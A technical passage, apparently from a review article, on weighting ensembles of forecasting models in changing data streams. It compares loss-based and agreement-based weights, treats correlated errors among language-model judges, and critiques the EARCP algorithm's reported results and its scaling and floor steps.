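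Wang and colleagues also tested three filters that estimate from the data how fast their weights should change. Pools that combined these filters with the raw models had overall errors of 681, 709 and 723. One filter reacted on the first day of the lockdown, moving more than half its internal probability to a faster setting. But it outputs a single blended forecast, so MLpol cannot weight its settings separately. They suggest that this is why it did worse than a pool in which every memory length is a separate candidate.

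TabICL, a pretrained model for tabular data, was rerun every day on all the data so far and had an error of 1,036. Its error fell to 723 when it was also given an index of government COVID restrictions. Adding the forecast made with this index to MELO's raw models and combiners lowered MELO's error to 602, so a pool with several memory lengths can still gain from a better model.

The test has one severe shift, and the models were never retrained, so the combiners had more error to correct than they would in a service that retrains regularly. All methods also received the actual temperatures, whereas a real service would have only forecasts.

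### When the models make the same mistakes

Wang and colleagues repeated the test on two datasets from TabReD, a benchmark of industrial prediction tasks split by date. One covers temperatures at weather stations and the other covers food delivery times. The pool had four models, two kinds of boosted trees and two neural networks. Compared with MLpol on the raw models, MELO lowered the error by 0.30% on the weather data and 0.24% on the delivery data.

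The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.97 and 0.98 on these datasets, compared with 0.43 on the first 300 days of the French data. When the errors are almost identical, no set of weights can make them cancel. To check whether careful tuning had made the models alike, Wang and colleagues added a version of one model with default settings. On the weather data, its error was 7% higher than the best tuned model's, but its errors still had correlations of 0.91 to 0.94 with the others'. They suspect the datasets' elaborate input features leave little room for different kinds of model to disagree.

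They suggest measuring the correlation before deployment and expecting little gain if it is above 0.95. Three datasets are weak evidence for a threshold, especially since they differ in more than correlation. Adding a constant can remove a lasting bias even if every model shares it exactly, so the tiny gains suggest that these two streams also had little lasting bias to remove.

### OneNet: a long memory with a short-term correction

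*OneNet* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2023), an earlier design with only two time scales, combined two neural forecasters that keep learning during the stream. One treats each variable separately, and the other models relationships between variables. The better of the two changed over time.

They started from the slow recovery of exponential weights after two models swap places, as in the running example. They call this the slow switch phenomenon. Lowering η does not fix it, because the weights then hardly move.

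The simplest remedy is to reset the weights every K rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove that this gives a better regret bound on short stretches, but it discards the long record, and someone has to choose K. OneNet instead adds two sets of weights:

1. Exponential weights on cumulative loss supply the long-term weight.
2. A small neural network takes the latest forecasts, already multiplied by their long-term weights, together with the actual outcome. It produces a correction for each model.
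3. OneNet adds the correction to the long-term weight and rescales the results to sum to 1.

The network trains to reduce the ensemble's error. The two forecasters train separately, each on its own error. If they trained on the ensemble's error, a forecaster with little weight would almost stop learning and might be useless by the time it was needed.

Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of weighting the same two forecasters on four datasets, forecasting 1, 24 and 48 steps ahead. The table gives the mean squared error, with a separate entry for the electricity dataset, which has 321 variables and much larger errors than the rest.

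| Weights | Electricity | Other three datasets | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.87 | 0.268 | 0.918 |
| Long-term only | 2.34 | 0.282 | 0.797 |
| Short-term only | 2.25 | 0.286 | 0.778 |
| OneNet | 2.21 | 0.260 | 0.747 |

Across all four datasets, OneNet's error was 19% lower than with equal weights, but nearly all of that reduction came from the electricity data. On the other three, the long-term and short-term weights each did worse than equal weights when used alone, while OneNet did 3% better, so combining the two time scales helped modestly.

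### Guarantees for every memory length at once

MELO's guarantee concerns total loss. Theorists have also looked for a single algorithm with low discounted regret for every smoothing factor at once, so that it performs well over both the last 50 rounds and the last 5,000.

The standard proof for combining learners with Hedge or Fixed Share fails when each learner uses a different smoothing factor, as Yang and colleagues explained in 2025. Hedge ranks all its candidates by one common measure. But a learner tuned to α = 0.9 has a guarantee only for losses discounted at 0.9, and one tuned to 0.99 only for losses discounted at 0.99, so no common measure covers both.

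Their solution builds the combination step by step. Each learner uses online gradient descent, which after every round shifts its decision slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. The memory lengths halve from one learner to the next, starting from the length of the whole stream. The algorithm starts with the longest memory and adds the shorter ones one at a time, each time mixing the new learner into the combination built so far. A special rule sets the new learner's share, and this rule has two properties:

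- Measured at any longer memory length, adding the new learner costs at most half of the largest possible loss in a single round.
- Measured at the new learner's own memory length, the mixture does almost as well as the new learner.

The order matters because adding each learner barely weakens the guarantees for longer memories. The guarantees also cover memory lengths between those of two learners, because a long-memory average of losses is a mixture of shorter-memory averages taken at different times.

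Not knowing the right smoothing factor multiplies the regret bound by about √(log T). The bound also has large constants. For a stream of 100,000 rounds, it falls below the largest possible discounted loss only for memory lengths above about 900 rounds, so it shows how regret grows but gives little information about short memories.

Yang and colleagues later showed that older algorithms already had this property. These algorithms are strongly adaptive, meaning their regret is low on every stretch of the stream, with a bound that depends on the stretch's length. Discounted regret averages the regrets over recent stretches, so it is also low for every α.

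One such algorithm, published in 2017, runs learners on blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and starts a new learner whenever a block ends. After a million rounds it runs only about 20 learners. Its bound has the same form as the 2025 one and holds for all smoothing factors between 0 and 1. For strongly curved losses such as squared error, the bounds of related algorithms grow with the logarithm of the memory length instead of its square root. Both papers are purely theoretical, so they don't show whether these algorithms would beat a simple pool like MELO's on real data.

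### Weight sharing over Bayesian learners

Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation*, combine a pool of Bayesian learners using exponential weights followed by the share update of Fixed Share. Each learner keeps a probability distribution over its parameters and updates it every round. The learners differ in settings normally fixed in advance, such as the learning rate. The learning rate acts much like a memory length because a higher rate follows changes faster and reacts more to noise.

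If the loss is the log loss of each learner's full predictive distribution and η = 1, the regret against the best of K learners on any stretch of n rounds is at most

ln(K/σ) + 2nσ

With eight learners and a share rate σ of 0.001, the bound is 9.2 for a stretch of 100 rounds, 11 for 1,000 and 29 for 10,000. It holds wherever the stretch begins, so old losses cannot delay recovery indefinitely. The second term dominates on long stretches, and the best σ is about 1/n, so a single share rate works best for one stretch length. Jun and Ohn mention strongly adaptive methods as a possible next step.

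The guarantee is weaker if the rule scores each learner by its average loss over its parameter distribution. The regret bound then grows roughly with the square root of the stretch's length. Jun and Ohn still recommend this score when the operator cares about the average loss, as when setting the width of prediction intervals.

The experiments used eight learning rates, each double the last, on six regression and classification datasets with a share rate of 0.001. The best learning rate differed between datasets, and the combination stayed close to the best learner in hindsight on all six. On several datasets, one version of the combination had a lower average loss than any of its eight learners.

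Their test on a changing stream used no weight sharing. The function to be learned changed after rounds 1,000 and 2,000. The pool held 18 Gaussian process models with different assumptions about how quickly the function varies and how noisy the data are. Each model used only the latest 250 observations. After both changes, the weights moved to models that suited the new function, and the error rose relatively little. The short memory was inside the models, as in MELO, and the weighting rule counted every past loss.

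## Agreement between models as a second signal

The rules described so far set weights from losses alone, so they cannot adjust the weights until outcomes arrive, and noise in those outcomes moves the weights. The models' predictions are available sooner. If ten models forecast mild weather and one forecasts snow, the operator can see the disagreement before anyone measures the temperature. Some weighting rules use agreement as a second signal and give more weight to models that agree with the others.

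### Measuring agreement

For classification, a model's agreement score in a round is the share of the other models that predict the same class. If six of the ten other models match its prediction, the score is 0.6.

For regression, exact matches are rare, so the score falls with distance instead. One option is to take the mean absolute difference d_i between model i's prediction and each of the others, and set

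a_i = e^(−d_i/s)

where s is a scale in the units of the predictions. If three models predict 11, 11 and 8 and s is 3, the first two score 0.61 and the third scores 0.37.

Scores from a single round are noisy, so the operator smooths them with the same moving average as the losses. The smoothed agreement c_i can then enter the weights next to the smoothed accuracy q_i (for regression, the smoothed loss with a minus sign):

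w_i is proportional to e^(η·[(1 − λ)·q_i + λ·c_i])

With λ = 0, this is the smoothed rule from before, and with λ = 1, outcomes have no influence at all.

Agreement between models can be measured without knowing the outcome, so it can update the weights immediately even if the outcome arrives weeks later. It also gives N − 1 comparisons per model each round, while the loss gives only one, so it may steady the weights when losses are noisy. But agreement helps only if the models that agree most with the others are also the most accurate.

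### When agreement tracks accuracy

Suppose three binary classifiers, A, B and C, have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 and make independent errors. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so A agrees with B in 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of rounds, and with C equally often. B and C agree in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of rounds. Mean agreement with the other two models is 58% for A and 55% for B and C, so the best model gets the highest score.

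This works because the truth is the only thing that the three models' predictions have in common. For any number of binary classifiers with independent errors, the difference in mean agreement between two models is

(difference in their accuracies) × (sum of 2p − 1 over all the other models) / (N − 1)

where p is each other model's accuracy. The ranking is therefore right as long as the other models are, taken together, better than guessing.

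The strength of the signal depends on the pool. In the example, A and B differ by 0.3 in accuracy but only 0.03 in agreement, and it takes about 30 times as many rounds to tell them apart by agreement as by their errors. If the pool had eight more models, and all nine models other than A and B had an accuracy of 0.9, the agreement gap would be 0.22. Agreement would then separate A from B almost as quickly as the outcomes do.

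If C is instead a copy of B, both still have an accuracy of 0.6, but they agree in every round, so each one's mean agreement rises to (0.58 + 1)/2 = 0.79. A's stays at 0.58. The ranking has reversed although no model's accuracy has changed, and B and C, which make the same mistakes, now score higher than A.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Statisticians have worked on a more ambitious version of this idea since 1979, when Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate several observers' error rates without knowing any correct answers. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, describe the usual procedure for yes-or-no questions:

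1. Guess the answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Treating the guesses as true, estimate how often each model is right on positive and on negative cases.
3. Guess the answers again with a weighted vote in which more reliable models count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guesses stop changing.

If a model is equally accurate on both kinds of case, its weight in the vote is 2·ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its accuracy. An accuracy of 0.9 gives a weight of 4.4 and an accuracy of 0.6 gives 0.8, so A would outvote B and C together. But the procedure can settle on a poor solution if the guesses in step 1 are bad.

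Parisi and colleagues found a more direct route. Code each prediction as +1 or −1. If errors are independent given the true answer, the covariance between two models' predictions is

(2π_i − 1) · (2π_j − 1) · (1 − b²)

π is a model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases. b is the share of positive cases minus the share of negative cases. The last factor is the same for every pair, so it does not affect the ranking.

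In the example with independent errors and equal classes, the covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 between A and B, 0.16 between A and C, and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 between B and C. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is (2π_A − 1)². Its square root is 0.8, so A's accuracy is 0.9. The same steps give 0.6 for B and C. The three models' predictions are therefore enough to recover all three accuracies exactly, without labels.

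Even if the errors are independent, the method has two practical limits. First, the covariances stay the same if every model's right and wrong answers are swapped, so the method has to assume that most of the models are better than chance. Second, it needs a lot of data. An estimated covariance has a standard error of about 1/√S after S rounds. After 625 rounds that is 0.04, as large as the covariance between B and C. After 10,000 rounds it falls to 0.01, but the method also assumes that all the cases come from one distribution, and a shifting stream may not stay the same for that long.

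Copying causes far larger errors. If C is a copy of B, the covariance between them is 1, and the same calculation gives A an accuracy of 0.58 and gives B and C an accuracy of 1.0, however accurate they really are.

Knowing the accuracies in advance would not remove the problem. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case with three annotators, two of which tend to make the same mistakes. Even when given each annotator's true error rates, a rule that assumes independence picks the opposite label from the correct calculation, because it treats the two correlated votes as separate evidence.

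A larger pool gives some protection. Four models have six covariances but only four unknown accuracies, so if the assumption is false, the covariances may not fit any set of accuracies. Parisi and colleagues prove that a group of models that follows a target other than the truth adds a second, separate pattern to the covariances. Their vote, weighted by estimates of 2π − 1, resists such a group if it is small, but two copies in a pool of three models are a majority.

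### Agreement under distribution shift

The most encouraging evidence comes from image classifiers. Earlier work had found that when many networks' accuracies on shifted data are plotted against their accuracies on data like their training data, the points often lie close to a straight line (after a transformation that stretches values near 0 and 1). *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) evaluated hundreds of neural networks and found that agreement between pairs of them, plotted the same way, often lies on nearly the same line. Fitting the agreement line requires no labels from the shifted data, so an operator can use it to estimate each model's accuracy on that data from its accuracy on the original data.

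| Shifted data | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | Fit (R²), accuracy | Fit (R²), agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, later years and other regions | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| New photographs for ImageNet | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Wildlife cameras at new locations | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Tumour tissue from another hospital | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

Where the line fitted well, the accuracy estimates were off by 2 percentage points or less on average. The line did not fit in the last two rows, but the operator could have seen the poor fit from the agreement data alone.

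This result is less useful for weighting, however. The basic version, which *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) also describes, uses the same line to predict every model's new accuracy from its old accuracy. If the line slopes upwards, the predicted order of the models is the same as the old one. The method can therefore show that all the models have got worse, but not that a different model is now the best, which is the information a weighting rule needs. Baek and colleagues also found that the two lines coincide for neural networks but not for random forests, linear models or other types, and an ensemble of different kinds of model usually contains some of these.

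In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models, comparing how well ten label-free methods ranked the models by accuracy. The agreement method's ranking had a correlation above 0.7 with the true ranking on 20 datasets, a larger number than for any other method. The correlation was −0.64 on a tumour dataset and −0.53 on a chest X-ray dataset, so the method tended to rank more accurate models lower on both.

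The three datasets built around misleading shortcuts were among the hardest. In one, nearly all the blond people in the training photographs are women, and the test photographs show blond men. Models trained on this dataset tend to be confident that the men are not blond, so they agree with each other on wrong answers, and the rank correlation was only 0.16.

Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested the plain agreement score. They fitted a simple white blood cell classifier on top of each of 15 pretrained image models and applied them to images from other laboratories and scanners. The rank correlation with accuracy under the largest shift was 0.27 for accuracy on the original scanner and 0.88 for mean agreement with the other models. Choosing a model by its original accuracy lost an average of 0.235 on a 0-to-1 performance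 scale, compared with 0.051 when choosing by agreement.

Those test sets contained equal numbers of each cell type, whereas real blood is mostly neutrophils. Sharma and Tapadiva's other label-free signal, based on how evenly a model spreads its predictions over the classes, did even better on the balanced images. With realistic proportions, choosing by that signal lost between 0.25 and 0.37. They did not run this check for agreement, so nobody knows whether its 0.88 would hold with realistic proportions.

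Agreement looks most reliable as a signal of accuracy when the models differ a lot in quality. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) had four models, each in two modes, read which way the symbols on eye charts point. Agreement with the group's consensus correlated with accuracy at 0.998. But the accuracies were as far apart as 43%, 64% and 97%, and each model's answers counted toward the consensus it was scored against. The models also shared a tendency to answer "right", so on the chart where every symbol pointed right, agreement and accuracy would have matched even if the models had only been guessing.

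### Language models make the same mistakes

Independence of errors is a poor assumption for language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (71 models, 14,042 questions) and 42% on the other (349 models, 12,032 questions). Random choice among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models. Part of the overlap arises because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but shared wrong answers raise an agreement score whatever their cause.

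Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, against 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the overlap as a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven companies judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, for example whether one contradicts the other. If k voters have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth

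k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

independent voters. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. With φ at that level, no number of extra models could bring the total above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, where independent errors would have given about 94%, and the best single model scored 71.8%. On two similar datasets the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

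Kohli's models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest, and human annotators showed moderate or high disagreement on two thirds of the items. But newer models also fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, about 2.5 times the rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models. No rule that selects one of the models' answers can get those problems right. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

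An obvious response is to choose models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight models that judged whether statements were true. They start from an exact formula. If two models accept false statements at rates p_1 and p_2, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, they both accept the same false statement with probability

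p_1·p_2 + ρ·√(p_1(1 − p_1))·√(p_2(1 − p_2))

If two models each accept 20% of false statements and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the probability that both accept a given false statement is 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 would lower this to 8.2%. Reducing both error rates to 15% and leaving the correlation at 0.36 would lower it more, to 6.8%.

In the experiments, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models' judgements, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false statements. With another method, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Using models from several companies therefore does little to make agreement trustworthy, and choosing more accurate models does more.

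A model's agreement with itself has a similar limit. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined data in which 53 people sampled 50 answers per question from models of the GPT-4.1 family. The rank correlation between how often a model repeated its most common answer and whether that answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. The largest model was the most consistent. On graduate-level science questions, it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

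### The conflict with diversity

Even if agreement ranks the models correctly, weighting by it reduces the gain from averaging. For squared error, that gain equals the spread of the models' predictions, and weights that favour agreement shrink the spread.

Suppose three models predict 11, 11 and 8 and the truth is 10. The third model has the largest error, yet the equal average is right. If each model is instead weighted in inverse proportion to the square of its distance from that average, the weights become 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, and the ensemble predicts 10.67. The models' weighted mean squared error falls from 2 to 1.33, but the weighted variance of their predictions falls from 2 to 0.89, so the ensemble's squared error rises from 0 to 0.44.

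The current-forecast half of the method in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (Su, Guo and Zhang, 2026) would produce these weights on its own. To protect the ensemble from extreme forecasts, it chooses the weights that minimise Σ w_i²·(x_i − m)², where x_i is model i's forecast and m is the centre of the forecasts. If the predictions had been 12, 10 and 8, the middle model would have received all the weight, so rewarding agreement can cause collapse in a single round.

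Su and colleagues point out that an expert far from the consensus may have information that the others lack. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025) scored 18 language models' grades for programming assignments against the models' own consensus. It likewise warns that this method makes models similar to the group look accurate and penalises outliers even when they are correct.

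Agreement is least reliable as a signal when a shift pushes most of the models below chance. If the three classifiers with independent errors go through a shift that leaves A's accuracy at 0.9 but lowers that of B and C to 0.3, A agrees with each of them in 34% of rounds, while they agree with each other in 58%. The mean agreement is then 0.34 for A and 0.46 for B and C, so the most accurate model scores lowest. The method of Parisi and colleagues makes a larger error because it assumes that most models are better than chance. It would estimate A's accuracy at 0.1 and that of the other two at 0.7.

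The cold spell at Chamonix was a case of this kind. An agreement score would have lowered the weights of the two accurate forecasts further every day, whereas the losses at least moved in their favour. Agreement does the most harm in the rounds just after a shift, when the old losses are also misleading and a fast signal would be most useful.

### Limiting the damage

The simplest precaution is to keep λ, agreement's share of the combined score, small. In the example with the copied classifiers, A keeps the highest combined score as long as λ is below 0.59. If A's accuracy were only 0.65, the limit would drop to 0.18. But a small λ limits the benefit. With independent errors and λ = 0.1, accuracy contributes 0.27 to the gap between A and B, and agreement adds only 0.003. Agreement makes a difference mainly between models with nearly equal losses, or while the operator is waiting for outcomes.

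Su and colleagues combine the two signals in one optimisation. A second term pulls the weights towards prior weights, which can come from each expert's past accuracy, and a tuning parameter sets the strength of that pull. On Walmart sales and surveys of professional economic forecasters, the method beat competitors that use only current forecasts and competitors that use only past results. It did well most consistently when neither signal dominated. This is the best evidence that closeness to the group can be useful alongside other signals, although neither test isolated periods when most forecasters were misled together.

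Another approach weights models by their accuracy on labelled data instead of their agreement, so a model gets no extra weight for resembling the others. In *Test-time collective prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Guo and colleagues, 2021), several organisations each hold a model and some labelled data that they don't want to share. Each organisation measures every model's squared error on its own cases most similar to the new one, and sets its trust in each model in inverse proportion to that error. The organisations then repeatedly replace their predictions with trust-weighted averages of everyone's until all the predictions are the same. With enough data, the result equals weighting each model by the inverse of its mean squared error.

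These weights ignore any correlation between the models' errors, so a model included twice would count twice. The theory also assumes that outcomes depend on inputs in the same way in every organisation's data, so it does not cover a shift that changes that relationship.

To correct for copies, the operator can group models whose predictions nearly always match and count each group once. For the copied classifiers, this leaves A and one copy of B, which agree in 58% of rounds, so both score 0.58. This removes the false ranking, but agreement always gives two models the same score, so it can't rank them at all.

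More elaborate corrections have had mixed results. Kohli weighted the judges using the correlations between their errors, estimated from correct answers. These weights closed about a fifth of the gap to independent voting on one dataset and did worse than a plain majority vote on another. The Dawid–Skene procedure scored 70.7% on the main dataset, where the majority vote scored 72.0%, and 89.5% on another, where the majority vote scored 88.7%. Keeping only the best judge from each company reduced the panel from 2.2 effective votes to 1.9, because the best judges made mistakes on the same hard items.

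Agreement between models may be more useful for flagging doubtful cases than for setting weights. Kohli's nine judges were right on 90.9% of the items where they were unanimous and on 63.1% of the rest. When agreement is low, the operator can therefore send the case to a person, widen the stated uncertainty or check the models sooner, without deciding which model is at fault. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that researchers often use disagreement between models to monitor how well they generalise. The trees that activate the biased quantiles in the Météo-France study use the spread between forecasts in a similar way.

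The warning does not appear when all the models are wrong in the same way. When Kohli's panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that catches some of these cases without labels. It presents each model with a statement and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models both accept both statements, they must share an error. After the models' general bias towards "yes" was removed, the check caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. It misses cases in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

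## EARCP: one algorithm with smoothing, agreement and a floor

*EARCP* (Amega, 2025) combines smoothed losses, agreement scores and a weight floor in one algorithm. Its French name describes an ensemble that regulates itself by coherence, meaning agreement between models, and performance. Mike Amega, an independent researcher, released the code in November 2025 and a preprint in March 2026. Amega wrote the preprint alone and ran the tests. The software is free for research, personal projects and organisations with revenue under $100,000 a year.

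### One round of EARCP

After each outcome, EARCP recalculates the weights in six steps. The numbers are the default settings.

1. Smooth each model's loss with α = 0.9 and put a minus sign in front, so that a higher score is better.
2. Smooth each model's mean agreement with the other models, with α = 0.85.
3. Rescale both scores across the pool so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0. This is min-max scaling: subtract the lowest score, then divide by the range.
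4. Combine them as β · performance + (1 − β) · agreement, with β = 0.7. This β is 1 − λ in the earlier notation, so agreement has a share of 0.3.
5. Apply a softmax with sensitivity η_s = 5.
6. Raise every weight below 0.05 to 0.05, then divide all the weights by their sum.

The subscript distinguishes EARCP's sensitivity η_s from η, which has different units. η_s multiplies a smoothed average, so it is the inverse of the softmax temperature τ. Without steps 3 and 6, and with β = 1, the rule would be discounted exponential weights with η = (1 − 0.9) × 5 = 0.5, the setting the running example used for smoothing.

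In this example with three models, A has the lowest loss and B agrees most with the others:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed loss | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Smoothed agreement | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Scaled performance | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Scaled agreement | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Combined score | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| Weight after the softmax | 0.237 | 0.748 | 0.015 |
| Final weight | 0.229 | 0.723 | 0.048 |

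B gets almost three quarters of the weight because its loss is close to A's and its agreement is the highest. Without step 3, the same inputs would give weights of 0.35, 0.44 and 0.20. Most of the difference between the weights therefore comes from the scaling, which the five-step summary in Amega's repository leaves out. A programmer who followed that summary would build an algorithm that spreads weight much more evenly.

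### The reported results

Amega tested EARCP on electricity forecasting, human activity recognition and financial prediction. The four neural networks in the pool were a convolutional network, an LSTM, a transformer and a deep Q-network, which comes from reinforcement learning. The stacking baseline trains a second model to combine the networks' predictions, and the offline mixture-of-experts baseline learns its weighting before the test. The electricity row gives the root mean squared error, where lower is better. The Sharpe ratio in the last row measures return relative to its volatility.

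| Task | Best single model | Equal weights | Stacking | Offline mixture of experts | Hedge | EARCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, error | 0.124 ± 0.008 | 0.118 ± 0.006 | 0.112 ± 0.007 | 0.109 ± 0.006 | 0.107 ± 0.005 | 0.098 ± 0.004 |
| Activities, accuracy (%) | 91.2 ± 1.1 | 92.8 ± 0.9 | 93.1 ± 1.0 | 93.5 ± 0.8 | 93.9 ± 0.7 | 94.8 ± 0.6 |
| Finance, Sharpe ratio | 1.42 ± 0.18 | 1.58 ± 0.15 | 1.61 ± 0.14 | 1.65 ± 0.16 | 1.71 ± 0.12 | 1.89 ± 0.11 |

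EARCP came first on every task. Its error on the electricity data was 8.4% lower than Hedge's, and its Sharpe ratio was 10.5% higher. Their ranges just touch on the electricity data and overlap on the other two tasks, so EARCP's lead over Hedge is less secure than its lead over equal weights.

The table can't show where the gain comes from. Hedge counts old losses as much as recent ones, and the baselines include neither Fixed Share nor a version of Hedge with discounted losses. If the best model changed during these streams, EARCP might lead only because it gives old losses less weight. Amega also credits EARCP with greater robustness during distribution shifts, but the figures are averages over whole tasks and don't isolate the rounds after a shift.

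Two claims in the preprint do not match its own tables. The first is that EARCP improves accuracy by 3.8% over the offline mixture of experts, but the table shows 94.8% against 93.5%, a gain of 1.3 points. The claimed figure is closer to the 3.6-point gain over the best single model. The second is that removing agreement lowers performance by 5 to 8%, but the ablation table, which shows results with one part of the method removed at a time, does not support this. The value of agreement in EARCP is therefore unclear.

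A separate test did not support it either. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) combined several language models on text unlike their training data. One version weighted each model at each token with a softmax over how far its predicted probabilities were from the ensemble's. Another used the entropy of each model's prediction, which measures its uncertainty. Neither beat equal weights, even when mixed with them. Neither version used past losses, so the result does not rule out a benefit from combining them with agreement.

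Amega's other ablations support the default settings. Values of β between 0.6 and 0.8 gave the best performance on most tasks, and results were stable with η_s between 3 and 7. With a floor of zero, the weights collapsed onto one model.

### The floor is lower than its setting

Suppose one of four models is the best on both signals and the other three tie for last. Its combined score is 1 and theirs are 0. The softmax gives the best model e⁵/(e⁵ + 3) = 0.980 and each of the others 0.0066. Step 6 raises the three small weights to 0.05, which brings the total to 1.130. Dividing by this total gives the best model 0.867 and each of the others 0.044, which is below the 0.05 floor.

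The shortfall is small with four models but grows with the size of the pool. Amega reports tests with up to 50 models. Fifty floors of 0.05 add up to 2.5, so no set of weights could satisfy them. If one of the 50 models has a softmax weight of 0.75 and the rest are all below 0.05, step 6 cuts the winner's weight to 0.23 and gives each of the others 0.016. The other 49 models then have equal weights, so the ranking among them is lost.

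The floor also helps explain why the results were stable for a range of sensitivities. With four models and one clear winner, the weights are:

| η_s | Winner after the softmax | Winner's final weight | Each other model's final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.175 |
| 3 | 0.870 | 0.853 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 0.980 | 0.867 | 0.044 |
| 7 | 0.997 | 0.869 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.870 | 0.043 |

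When one model is the clear winner, raising the sensitivity η_s above 3 barely changes the final weights, because the winner can never hold more than 1/1.15 = 0.870. The sensitivity matters more when the scores are spread between 0 and 1.

### Min-max scaling hides the size of a gap

With two models, step 3 gives the better one a performance score of 1 and the other a score of 0, whether their smoothed losses are 0.1 and 0.9 or 0.500 and 0.501. If β = 1, the softmax gives the better model 0.993 of the weight in both cases. Smoothing can reduce how often the models swap places, but it cannot reduce the effect of a small lead.

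In the worst case, two models take turns being right, so in each round one loses 1 and the other loses 0. With α = 0.9, the smoothed losses settle at 0.526 for the model that was just wrong and 0.474 for the other. The gap is only 0.05, but min-max scaling stretches it to 1, so the model that was just right gets 0.993 of the weight and is wrong in the next round. EARCP therefore loses 0.99 per round without its floor and 0.95 with it, while equal weights lose 0.5. Without the scaling, the model that was just right would get a weight of 0.565, and the loss would be 0.57 per round.

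De Rooij and colleagues used almost the same sequence to show how badly follow the leader can do. Over 1,000 rounds, its total loss was about 500 higher than that of the best single model, while plain Hedge had negligible regret if η was below about 0.01. With min-max scaling and two models, EARCP is close to follow the leader applied to smoothed losses.

Real models seldom alternate so regularly, but noise causes a milder form of the same effect. If two unbiased models are equally good and their errors are independent with variance 1, the equal average has an error variance of 0.5. Putting a weight of 0.993 on whichever model has the lower smoothed loss raises the variance to 0.987, which removes almost all the benefit of averaging. With the floor, the variance is 0.909.

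The scaled scores also depend on the worst model in the pool. If β = 1, A's smoothed loss is 0.1 and B's is 0.2, then B gets a weight of 0.007. Adding a third model, C, with a loss of 1 widens the range of losses from 0.1 to 0.9. B's scaled score then rises from 0 to 0.89 and its weight to 0.36, although neither A nor B has changed. Without the scaling, B's weight would stay at about 0.38 when C is added. An operator who adds or removes a poor model can therefore accidentally shift the weights between the good ones.

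Amplifying small differences is sometimes the aim. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) uses the same min-max scaling and softmax to turn text similarities into survey ratings. It started with a temperature of 0.2, equivalent to η_s = 5, and later found that 0.15 worked best. The similarities were close together, so the method had to amplify their differences to produce a rating. In EARCP, differences in smoothed loss are partly noise, and the same step amplifies the noise too.

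### Testing the regret bound

For losses between 0 and 1 that satisfy a convexity condition, Amega bounds EARCP's regret against the best single model by √(2T ln N) when β = 1, and by 1/β times as much when agreement also counts. The project's *EARCP* documentation describes this guarantee as "a hard mathematical safety net" against doing worse than the best model in the long run.

Seldin proves the first bound for ordinary Hedge, with η = √(2·ln N / T). It is twice the tighter Hedge bound given earlier because the proof uses a cruder estimate of the noise term. Amega applies Hedge's bound to EARCP by treating EARCP with β = 1 and α = 0 as Hedge.

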